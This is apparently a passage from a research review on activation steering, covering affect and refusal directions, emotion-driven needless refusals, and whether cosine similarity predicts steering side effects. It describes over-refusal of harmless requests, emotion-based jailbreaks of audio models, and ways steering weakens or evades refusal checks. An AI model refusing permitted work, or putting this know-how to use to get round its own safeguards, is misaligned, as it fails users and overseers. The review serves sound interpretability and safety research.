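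The word positions only partly fit the theory. On average, refusal and compliance words differ by 0.023 in valence but only 0.007 in arousal, although arousal was the more reliable way to control behaviour. The paper also reports an angle of 256 degrees between the two groups, which would mean they differ mainly in arousal, contrary to its coordinates.

Alternatively, steering may change the model's judgement of harm. A test by Zhao, Huang and colleagues could help to distinguish this from a purely lexical effect. In the test, a model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Low-arousal steering makes "no" more likely, so a purely lexical effect should lead to more "No" answers. If steering instead makes requests seem more harmful, the model should answer "Certainly" more often.

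Sun and colleagues steered every layer at every token, including while the model generated its reply. Another test would steer only while the model processes the request and stop before the reply begins. Any remaining effect on refusal could not come from directly changing word scores during the reply. If steering also shifted the request's representation along the harmfulness direction, that would support the explanation that it changes the model's judgement of the request.

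The lexical explanation seems more plausible for refusals than for the Claude results, because a few opening words can largely determine whether a reply is a refusal, while blackmail and cheating require a longer series of choices.

### When emotional wording causes needless refusals

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, tested whether emotional statements from users make models refuse harmless requests. They added a first-person emotional statement to each of 512 harmful and harmless requests, without changing the task. On harmless requests, the statement raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. It also moved the activations for these requests toward refusal on average, but harmful requests showed no consistent shift.

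The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier at each layer to separate refused requests from answered ones, using only the unemotional versions of the requests. They took the refusal direction from the weights of the classifier at the layer where it worked best. They then defined a refusal subspace using the 32 sparse autoencoder features whose vectors had the highest absolute cosine similarity with this direction.

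The next table shows how often the models refused harmless requests after a push of equal length along each vector. For the subspace, the researchers pushed along the projection of the refusal direction onto it.

| Push | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Refusal direction | 24.0% | 8.9% |
| Random direction | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Refusal direction projected onto the subspace | 32.8% | 11.7% |
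| Same, with a random subspace | 17.7% | 9.4% |

The projected direction had the largest effect in both models, but in Qwen its advantage over the random subspace was only about three replies out of 128. The original refusal direction did no better than a random one in Qwen. Miao and colleagues conclude that both the direction and the subspace control refusal, but the Qwen results support this only for the subspace.

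They also suggest that one direction is not enough to describe the effect of emotion. But the subspace test also pushes along a single vector, so it does not show that refusal needs several dimensions. Projection may just have removed noise from the classifier's weights, like the noise that made Jalal-Kamali's ridge regression directions unstable.

To reduce needless refusals, the researchers estimated how much emotional wording changed the 32 features on average, then subtracted that change. Subtracting it at its estimated size lowered refusals of harmless emotional requests by 2.6 percentage points in Llama and 4.9 in Qwen, while a random vector of the same length lowered them by 1.8 in both models. The results were clearer in Qwen when the researchers measured how strongly the first word of the reply favoured refusal. By that measure, the correction removed about a third of the effect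 of emotional wording, and the random vector removed none.

The main defence amplifies the correction by a factor of 20 in Llama and 10 in Qwen. Refusals of harmless emotional requests then fell to 7.3% in both models. That is roughly Qwen's refusal rate for unemotional requests but less than half of Llama's, so in Llama the correction must have reduced refusal generally as well as undoing the effect of emotion. Llama still answered no harmful requests, while the share Qwen answered rose from 0.5% to 2.1%. Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

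Other text experiments also link negative or subdued emotion to caution. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that low valence reduced the probability of unsafe output by up to 52.7%, and low arousal by up to 21.7%. High dominance, the sense of being in control, improved safety by 68.3%, but models often gave generic replies that they could not answer, so part of this gain may be needless refusal.

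### What is known about images and speech?

Studies have shown the link between affect directions and refusal mainly in text models. No study appears to have computed both kinds of direction in one vision-language or audio model, steered along one, and measured the behaviour tied to the other. Existing multimodal studies cover some of these steps.

Xing and colleagues came close to testing safety behaviour when they measured whether Qwen3-VL-8B calls a picture of a face "safe" or "dangerous". On AffectNet images, adding the anger vector divided the odds of "safe" by about 4, and adding the fear vector divided them by about 3. Adding the happiness vector multiplied them by 1.8. Subtracting these vectors had the opposite effects. On RAF-DB images, anger and fear had even larger effects, but the effects of disgust and sadness differed in direction between the two image sets.

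These results suggest that emotion steering can change a judgement of danger, but the lexical explanation applies here too. "Dangerous" is an unpleasant word and "safe" a pleasant one, so negative steering could favour "dangerous" without changing how the model interprets the picture. Asking for arbitrary labels, such as A and B, and swapping their meanings halfway through would test this. The experiment also has no random control.

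*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes affective steering in a vision-language model as shifting the decision criterion for hazard assessment. The term comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two classes from how readily it gives one of the answers. If H is the share of dangerous scenes that a model calls dangerous, and F the share of safe scenes that it calls dangerous, then

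sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose steering raises H from 70% to 84% and F from 30% to 48%. Sensitivity stays at about 1.05, while the criterion falls from 0 to −0.47. The model has become more cautious but no better at recognising danger.

The same calculation can be applied to refusal, with harmful requests in place of dangerous scenes. If we count every harmful request that Qwen3-8B did not answer as a refusal, emotional wording in the *EmoRSS* experiment lowered the criterion from about −0.3 to −0.9. Sensitivity changed less, from about 3.7 to 3.3, although these figures depend on very few harmful replies. Emotional wording seems to have made the model more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

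Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, measured how emotional wording affects the safety of five vision-language models. In all five, adding an emotional cue to harmful requests about images reduced the share that succeeded, by 7 to 26 percentage points. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share fell from 71.6% to 45.2%. Negative emotions reduced it most, but positive ones also reduced it, which resembles the finding that every emotion vector increased refusal in Llama. The baseline was the request alone, so adding an unemotional sentence might have had some of the same effect.

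The effect of a speaker's emotion on refusal varies from model to model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured refusals of spoken requests that sound harmful but are not, keeping the words the same while changing the speaker's emotion. Gemini 2.5 refused 65.8% of requests in a neutral voice, 68.5% in a happy one and 67.3% in a fearful one. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% in a neutral voice, 44.5% in a happy one and 45.5% in a fearful one. Within each model, happy and fearful voices shifted refusal in the same direction, so refusal may depend on whether speech is emotional rather than on whether the emotion is pleasant.

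In an exploratory analysis, *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) found that harmful requests in emotional speech lay further from the refusal end of Qwen2-Audio's refusal direction than the same requests in neutral speech. The analysis did not test whether an affect direction causes the shift.

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that moderate emotion often produced more unsafe replies than strong emotion did. Either stronger emotion does not simply move activations further along one direction, or refusal does not fall steadily along that direction, since otherwise the strongest emotion would be the riskiest.

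## Does similarity between two directions predict the effect of steering?

Sun and colleagues changed how often Llama refused requests by steering along an arousal axis almost perpendicular to its refusal direction. This result could be an exception, or the angle between two directions may generally be a poor predictor of the effect of steering. A short calculation shows when the angle should predict behaviour. Four studies have tested whether it does, on between 4 and 67 behaviours, with very different results.

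### The gradient of a behaviour

Let bⱼ be a score for behaviour j, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. For a small push, adding αvᵢ to the activations changes this score by about

Δbⱼ ≈ α vᵢ · gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to the activations at that layer. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

A researcher who compares directions computes vᵢ · vⱼ instead. Here vⱼ is the direction for behaviour j, usually a difference in means, which need not point the same way as gⱼ. Suppose that

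vᵢ = (1, 0), vⱼ = (0.6, 0.8), gⱼ = (−0.5, 1)

The cosine between vᵢ and vⱼ is 0.6. Steering one unit along vⱼ raises the score by 0.5, so vⱼ would pass a behavioural test. But steering one unit along vᵢ lowers the score by 0.5, despite the positive cosine.

Splitting vᵢ into a part along vⱼ and a part perpendicular to it shows why. If c is the cosine and w is the unit vector along the perpendicular part, then

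vᵢ · gⱼ = c (vⱼ · gⱼ) + √(1 − c²) (w · gⱼ)

The cosine predicts only the first term, a fraction c of the effect of steering along vⱼ. In the example, this term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the second term is 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, which outweighs it. If w were random, the second term would usually be small in thousands of dimensions, and the cosine would predict the effect well. The prediction fails when the perpendicular parts of steering vectors systematically affect the behaviour.

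Correlations in the data alone can make vⱼ and gⱼ differ. If the score is linear and the activations follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the difference in means between high-scoring and low-scoring inputs points along Σgⱼ. In the example, if the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 1.35 and a covariance of 1.1, Σgⱼ is (0.6, 0.8). Inputs that show the behaviour have a high first coordinate only because it tends to rise with the second. *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise distinguishes directions that discriminate between inputs from directions that steer outputs.

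The cosine is symmetric, so it cannot capture a difference between the effect of i on j and the effect of j on i. It also ignores the length of gⱼ, which measures how sensitive behaviour j is to steering in general.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The linear representation hypothesis supports a version of the common assumption that perpendicular directions are independent. In this version, concepts that do not logically interfere are perpendicular under a "causal inner product", which is a different measure from ordinary cosine similarity. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts cannot all be perpendicular in a two-dimensional space, so steering one must affect others. The same problem arises in any model with more concepts than dimensions.

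*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Steering along the features for one concept changed a classifier's log-odds for that concept, as intended, but also had significant effects on unrelated concepts.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied two perpendicular directions that both control refusal. One was the difference in means, and they found the other by gradient descent. They ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations for 128 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, even though removing a component along one vector leaves perpendicular components unchanged at the layer where it is removed.

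They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

where "x without μ" is the activation after ablating μ at that layer and all earlier ones. By penalising departures from these equations, the researchers found several nearly independent directions that still affected refusal more than random vectors did.

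Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged. Both may still influence the same behaviour, so steering along one may affect the behaviour associated with the other. For example, if the gradient for refusal is (1, 1), steering along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) increases refusal, although the two directions are perpendicular.

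The same study gives some evidence that the difference in means is not the best direction for changing behaviour. With layer and vector length held equal, directions found by gradient descent were better at inducing refusals of harmless instructions. On XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, they also produced more refusals of harmful requests at any given rate of false refusals.

The cosine between two directions can be a poor predictor of steering effects, whether it is low or higher. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* found that a persona vector with a low cosine to the refusal direction strongly affected refusal, although many of the steered replies were broken text. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors in a Qwen3.5 model, but steering did not change the model's behaviour. The earlier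 sections also described refusal directions, and text and image emotion vectors, that have similar effects despite large angles between them. Finding out how often the cosine fails would take a study of many pairs, not individual cases like these.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others. The behaviours range from empathy and use of analogies to harmful-intent detection and strictness in refusing. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found each direction by difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They counted a direction as validated only if steering along it changed the corresponding behaviour as intended.

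The test used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, the researchers generated four replies at each of five steering strengths. They capped the strength for each direction to keep the text coherent. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. The experiment used about 128,000 replies per model.

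Steering one behaviour also significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The table shows how well cosines predicted these side effects, as the percentage of variance explained for behaviours left out when fitting the prediction.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
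|---|---|---|---|
| Validated directions | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Variance explained by ordinary cosine | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |
| Correlation between cosine with refusal and effect on refusal | −0.22 | −0.13 | −0.11 |

The best measure in both Gemma models was a whitened cosine, which adjusts for the directions in which activations vary most. In Qwen, it was the ordinary cosine. The researchers chose the best measure after seeing the results, so even 23% is likely too high.

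The last row tests a common safety check, which treats a steering vector as safe if it has a low cosine with the refusal direction. If the check works, vectors that point toward the refusal direction should increase refusals and vectors that point away should reduce them, so the correlation should be clearly positive. It was slightly negative in all three models. The 95% confidence intervals include zero, but their upper ends are only 0.06 to 0.19, so a moderate positive correlation is unlikely.

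### Asymmetry explains only part of the failure

Steering toward one behaviour can increase a second, even when steering toward the second reduces the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering toward each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these reversals held up when the researchers split the prompts into random halves.

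No symmetric measure can predict both signs in such a pair. It predicts the same sign for both effects, so it gets exactly one of them right. If f is the share of pairs with opposite signs, the highest possible sign accuracy is

1 − f/2

This is 91% when f is 18% and 87% when f is 26%. A symmetric predictor could therefore still get most signs right, so asymmetry cannot be the main reason cosines perform so poorly.

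A table of steering effects can be split into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the two behaviours swap roles, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. The antisymmetric part made up 35 to 41% of the total squared effect, so a perfect symmetric predictor could account for roughly 60% of it, or somewhat less because these totals include each direction's effect on its own behaviour. The best similarity measure explained 23% of the variance.

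The rest of the failure must arise because similarity doesn't match the effects of steering even where those effects are symmetric. Curvature is probably a minor cause, since straight lines fitted most of the responses to steering well. Noise in the directions may contribute, because about 50 pairs of prompts is a small sample. Noise in the measured effects matters less, because the side effects ranked similarly in two separate halves of the prompts (correlations of 0.73 to 0.86).

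A more important cause is that the side effects share a few broad patterns. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model. It ranged from elaborate replies, with more initiative, examples and explanation, to terse ones. Many of the perpendicular parts in the earlier equation make replies longer or shorter, so they are not random across steering vectors.

When the researchers removed the main component that the steering directions shared, the variance explained by the ordinary cosine rose from 0.9% to 23.1% in Gemma-3-12B but fell from 19.4% to 2.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it hard to correct for the shared component in advance, because it can obscure the useful information in one model and contain most of it in another.

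The reversals also show that the covariance account of the difference in means is incomplete. If every vᵢ pointed along Σgᵢ, the effect of i on j would be proportional to gᵢᵀΣgⱼ. This value is the same in both orders, so the two effects could not have opposite signs.

### A forecast from unsteered replies

Ong and colleagues also built a predictor that treats the two behaviours differently. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies from each model and fitted two things. One was a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steering layer. The other was a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of steering i on behaviour j is

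(W vᵢ) · rⱼ = vᵢ · (Wᵀ rⱼ)

The right-hand side has the same form as the gradient formula, with Wᵀrⱼ as an estimate of gⱼ. In the earlier example, suppose the probe measures only the second coordinate, and the layers in between turn vᵢ = (1, 0) into (1, −0.5). The forecast is then −0.5, which is correct even though vᵢ and vⱼ have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

The next table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects when the forecast has no data on the effects of the steered behaviour. Only the last two methods require steering the model with the new vector. The comparison covers only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably.

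| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied at the steering layer | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the real change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Probe refitted to measured side effects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The propagation forecast ranked side effects better than either cosine did. Most of its error remained when the researchers replaced the predicted change in activations with the real one, so the error comes mainly from the probes. Refitting the probes to measured side effects roughly doubled the correlation in two models and raised it by half in the third. A linear readout can therefore predict much of what steering does, but it differs from the readout that best recognises the behaviour in ordinary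 text.

The researchers also tested whether the forecast predicts the correct sign. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the sign was correct for 68% in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common sign would be correct for 50 to 58%. However, the ordinary cosine was correct for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it predicted to be largest, and the difference between the methods is not statistically significant. The clearest advantages of propagation are therefore that it ranks effects better and can cover behaviours that have no validated steering direction.

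The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15%. Some behaviours change easily whatever the researcher steers. The length of gⱼ represents this sensitivity, but the cosine between two steering directions does not include it.

These results depend on an AI judge's scores. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on the replies both scored, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

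### Seven behaviours at seven depths

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran a smaller test with more control over where and how strongly to steer. The test covered four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and coordination with other AIs. Raj steered along each behaviour's direction and measured the effect on the other six. Testing these 42 pairs at seven depths in four models gave 1,176 measurements. Each steering vector was 20% as long as the average activation at its layer. The outcome was the average probability of choosing, from two options, the answer that matched the measured behaviour.

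The cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because none of the other 5,039 ways of assigning the seven labels gave as strong a correlation. The correlation was positive in every model, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37. But when Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, it was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

Raj concludes that geometry gives some information about the direction of an effect but does not determine its size. The contrast between the two correlations is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a single weak relationship could produce both. If cosines and effects were normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.29, their absolute values would have a correlation of only about 0.07.

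The average effect was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. Effects that small are hard to rank reliably, which may have lowered the correlations.

### When overlap with refusal tracks safety

The strongest evidence that cosine similarity predicts the effect of steering comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They tested whether steering with vectors for nine other behaviours weakens or strengthens a model's safety as a side effect. They used 100 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each vector, they measured how much the share of unsafe replies changed between steering against the behaviour and steering toward it. They then compared this change with the cosine similarity between the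 vector and the refusal direction.

The test used the requests alone and with each of two simple attack prompts, giving 18 combinations of model and setting. In 17 of them, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.99. Vectors pointing toward refusal made models safer, and those pointing away from it made them less safe. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B with one attack prompt, where the correlation was 0.15.

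The researchers also tested two vectors on harmless requests in the Qwen models, and the pattern held. Steering along the vector that pointed strongly toward refusal sharply increased false refusals, and steering along the one that pointed strongly away from it reduced them.

Each correlation is uncertain because each test uses only nine vectors. A correlation of −0.93, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.99 to −0.70. The 18 tests also all use the same nine behaviours, so they are not independent replications. Li and colleagues describe the cosines as falling into two groups, so part of each correlation may reflect a single difference between those groups. Even so, a relationship this strong across three model families is hard to dismiss.

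To test whether the overlap caused the changes in safety, the researchers next subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. This removes the first term of the earlier decomposition and leaves the second. If the overlap were the whole cause, the average change in unsafe replies should have fallen to zero, but it fell by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B with one attack prompt, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

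The subtraction is therefore a useful but incomplete defence. Its result also shows that the cosine can predict an effect well without measuring its main cause. This would happen if vectors that point away from the refusal direction also tend to point away from other directions that promote refusal. The cosine would then predict the total effect, even though most of it came from the perpendicular part. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining effect: refusal may occupy several dimensions, and later layers may turn the perpendicular part into movement along the refusal direction.

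The experiment has no control that removes an equally large component along another direction, so a little of the reduction might come from using shorter vectors. Still, the reduction is consistent across models, which suggests that the overlap has a modest causal role.

### Which emotions leak into each other?

Only one of the four studies, Kuli's work on emotion in Moshi's speech, uses a multimodal model. Across separate groups of speakers, the directions for anger, happiness and surprise were almost as similar to one another as each was to the direction for the same emotion from another group. The direction for sadness was less similar to the other three. When the same voices were used for both directions, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices.

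If cosine similarity predicts how steering toward one emotion affects the others, steering toward anger, happiness or surprise should also produce the other two, and steering toward sadness should produce only sadness. The table shows the average probability that a separate classifier assigned to each emotion when Moshi spoke 720 neutral sentences.

| Steered toward | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
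|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Happiness | 0.007 | 0.481 | 0.057 | 0.276 |
| Sadness | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.650 | 0.015 |
| Surprise | 0.002 | 0.463 | 0.186 | 0.136 |

The broad prediction holds. Results were similar when Moshi generated its own words in conversation, although fewer than half of those replies contained enough speech to score.

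Within the group of three, cosine similarity was a much weaker guide to the effect of steering. Anger's closest neighbour across speakers was surprise, but steering toward anger produced happiness far more often than surprise. Steering toward anger doubled the probability of "happy", whereas steering toward happiness left "angry" below 0.01. Steering toward surprise raised the probability of "sad" from 0.035 to 0.186, even though the surprise and sadness directions are far apart.

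Moshi's limited ability to express some emotions explains part of this. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through the model without steering, the output kept only 40% of the original anger score, compared with 85% for happiness. Moshi can barely express anger, so the gradient of the "angry" score is small and anger will rarely appear as a side effect of steering, whatever the angle between the two directions.

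### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Directions | Outcome | Steering strength | How well the cosine predicted effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 47 to 52 per model | Judge's scores for 67 behaviours | As strong as coherent text allowed | Explained 1 to 19% of variance |
| Raj | 7 | Choice between two answers | 20% of average activation length | Rank correlation of 0.29 |
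| Li and colleagues | 9, against refusal | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Up to 1.5 times the original vector | Correlation of −0.78 to −0.99 in 17 of 18 tests |
| Kuli | 4 | Emotion in the voice | 30% of typical activation length at the first layer steered, less at two later ones | Separated sadness from the rest |

The results of the first two studies are more similar than their headline figures, which use different measures. Ong and colleagues report variance explained, which is roughly the square of a correlation, so Raj's correlation of 0.29 would correspond to about 8%. In Ong and colleagues' main comparison, the rank correlations for the ordinary cosine were 0.14 to 0.28. Both studies therefore found a weak positive relationship across many kinds of behaviour.

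Li and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.9. They measured a single outcome, so differences in sensitivity between behaviours could not weaken the correlation. This may explain part of the difference, but measuring one outcome at a time is not enough to produce a correlation that high. When Ong and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each behaviour, the average for the ordinary cosine was still only 0.14 to 0.23.

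The share of unsafe replies can only vary between 0 and 100%, so the steeper a regression line is, the smaller the range of cosines it can cover. In Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues' line for one attack prompt was so steep that the nine cosines can have spanned at most about 0.3, so a wide range of cosines is not the explanation either. The range matters more in the speech study, where the gap between sadness and the other emotions was large enough to predict the effect of steering, but the small gaps within the group of three were not.

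The choice of behaviours probably matters. Li and colleagues' nine behaviours include sycophancy, survival instinct and attitudes toward gay rights, which are plausibly related to a model's values or its willingness to comply. Most of Ong and colleagues' behaviours concern style or working habits, such as giving examples or checking code. But Raj's study includes six of Li and colleagues' nine behaviours and two of their models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Raj's published correlations combine all seven behaviours in that study. Analysing refusal separately would show whether the strong relationship holds in Raj's data too.

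The two studies also measured refusal on different kinds of prompts. Li and colleagues used harmful requests, some with attack prompts that brought the models closer to answering, so a little steering could change whether they refused. Only one of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets contained borderline-harmful requests, and they averaged the effect on refusal over all six. A model has little reason to refuse a request for a short story, so steering may have no visible effect on refusal there, even if the vector overlaps strongly with the refusal direction.

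The two studies also found their refusal directions differently. Li and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless requests to get candidate directions, then chose the one that best controlled refusal in a validation test. This selection favours a direction with a large effect on refusal, so the chosen direction should be closer to the gradient. Ong and colleagues contrasted prompts that expressed strict refusal with prompts that suppressed it, and required only that steering along the resulting direction had a significant effect with the expected sign.

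Steering strength is harder to compare. Ong and colleagues' limits were below 10% of the average activation length in almost every case in the Gemma models, but 30 to 80% in Qwen2.5-7B, where the ordinary cosine also worked best. With only three models, that may be a coincidence. The layer matters too. In an additional test on Gemma-3-4B, the cosine explained none of the variance when Ong and colleagues steered each behaviour at its own layer instead of a shared one.

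Researchers could test which of these differences matters most by steering one model along both sets of directions, at the same layer and relative strength, and measuring how often it refuses the same harmful requests. If the cosine predicted refusal only for Li and colleagues' nine vectors, the choice of behaviours would probably explain the larger study's weak result. If it predicted refusal for both sets, the explanation would more likely be that study's prompts or its method of finding the refusal direction.

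## Does the geometry of one direction show whether steering along it will work?

This section covers the more basic question of whether steering along a direction will change the behaviour that the direction came from. Researchers often have many candidate directions, from different layers or prompts, and steering a model along each one takes time. A property of the direction itself, measured without steering, could show which candidates are worth testing.

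Separability is the obvious property to check. It measures how well positions along the direction distinguish the two kinds of input used to find it. MARS, the image defence described earlier, chooses its layer partly on this basis. But several experiments show that a direction can separate safe from unsafe inputs almost perfectly even when the model does not use it to decide whether to refuse.

### Clear separation with little control

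In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) tested the assumption in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes an image before the language decoder receives it. They compared activations for 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs at each layer, looking for layers where the angle between the activations of a safe and an unsafe input was larger than the angle between those of two inputs of the same kind. They chose to study layers 7 to 10 and layers 18 to 22. At layer 20, projecting the activations onto the difference in means (unsafe minus safe) separated the two groups with little overlap.

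The researchers then steered every image token in each region. Positive strengths amplify each token's component along the direction, and the negative strengths reverse it.

| Strength | Layers 7–10: unsafe / safe inputs refused | Layers 18–20: unsafe / safe inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 96% / 88% | 84% / 20% |
| −2 | 82% / 30% | 82% / 26% |
| 0 | 84% / 32% | 84% / 32% |
| 0.5 | 84% / 24% | 82% / 28% |
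| 1 | 94% / 60% | 82% / 32% |
| 2 | 70% / 44% | 84% / 38% |
| 4 | 6% / 8% | 80% / 66% |

Steering at layers 7 to 10 changed the refusal rate for unsafe inputs from 84% to between 6% and 96%. At layers 18 to 20, the rate stayed between 80% and 84%, even though the direction clearly separates safe from unsafe inputs there. Steering at these later layers did affect safe inputs, whose refusal rate rose from 20% at the lowest strength to 66% at the highest. A direction that represents danger should have this effect on safe inputs, but it is unclear why unsafe inputs did not respond too.

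The results for the early layers do not fit a linear reading, in which refusal rises or falls steadily with position along the direction. Refusals rose at strength 1, fell sharply at strength 4, and rose again when the strength was −4. Part of the explanation may be the steering method. Most steering adds the same vector to every token, whereas this method multiplies the component that each token already has along the unit direction e:

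h′ = h + α (h · e) e

Steering multiplies the old component by 1 + α, so tokens with positive and negative components move in opposite directions. The multiplication may compound if the researchers apply it at each of the four layers in turn. A strength of −2 would then reverse the component's sign four times and could leave it roughly where it started, which might be why that strength had so little effect. So α is a poor guide to how far the activations moved, or even in which direction.

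Strong steering also made the model worse at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure introduced earlier, was about 1.5 without steering, 1.3 at strength 1, 0.6 at −4 and −0.2 at 4. At the two extremes, the model refused nearly everything or nearly nothing. The study has no random control, and another of its experiments shows why one is needed. Shrinking all image activations in layers 7 to 10 by 15%, which involves no safety direction, made the model refuse 100% of unsafe inputs and 99% of safe ones.

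The paper does not give the number of inputs in the steering test. Every rate is an even percentage, which would be consistent with 50 inputs per group. If so, the rise from 84% to 94% is only five inputs. The baseline also differed between experiments, and was 72% in the shrinking experiment. The rise in refusals of safe inputs from 32% to 60% and the fall to 6% are harder to attribute to chance.

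Karamat and colleagues found a similar geometry in InternVL2.5-4B but did not steer that model, so the evidence about steering comes from only one model. The layers where steering is useful may differ in other models, since late layers generally responded most in Yin and colleagues' audit of language decoders.

### How can a model hold information that its output does not use?

A language model chooses its next word by comparing scores, and a distinction can be present in its activations without changing which word wins. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for questions about invented places and −1 for questions about real ones, and the second is always 12. If the model's preference for a refusal word over an answer word is

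0.5 × first coordinate − second coordinate

then the preference is −11.5 for invented places and −12.5 for real ones. The first coordinate separates the questions perfectly, but the model answers both. To make it refuse, a researcher would have to push the first coordinate above 24, far outside its natural range.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case that resembles this. When asked for facts about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", Gemma 2-2B made up an answer about 70% of the time. From layer 5 onward, a linear classifier perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones, including questions it wasn't fitted on. The difference in means between the two groups separated them just as well, but steering along it made the model refuse less often.

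The researchers attribute the failure to the model's tendency to copy the name in the question. Near the end of the network, the activation for the Norlandia question gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the first fragment of the name. A classifier could use the component that distinguished invented from real entities, but removing that component hardly changed the prediction.

They also measured the angle between a detection direction and a control direction. They built the control direction by taking the model's output vectors for words that often begin a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracting those for words that often begin an answer, such as "Yes". They built the detection direction in the same way from cautious and confident opening words. The cosine between the two was 0.12 to 0.20 in four text models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In Gemma 2-2B, the cosine between the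 control direction and the difference in means was −0.06.

Galeone and colleagues treat the small positive cosine as a robust feature of all four models, but the word lists may explain it. "I" is on the promoted side of both contrasts, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" switches sides. If the vectors for different words were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

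(1 + 1 − 1) / √(10 × 8) ≈ 0.11

where 10 and 8 are the numbers of words in the two contrasts. The directions are still nearly perpendicular, so the main finding stands, but the agreement between models is less informative than it looks.

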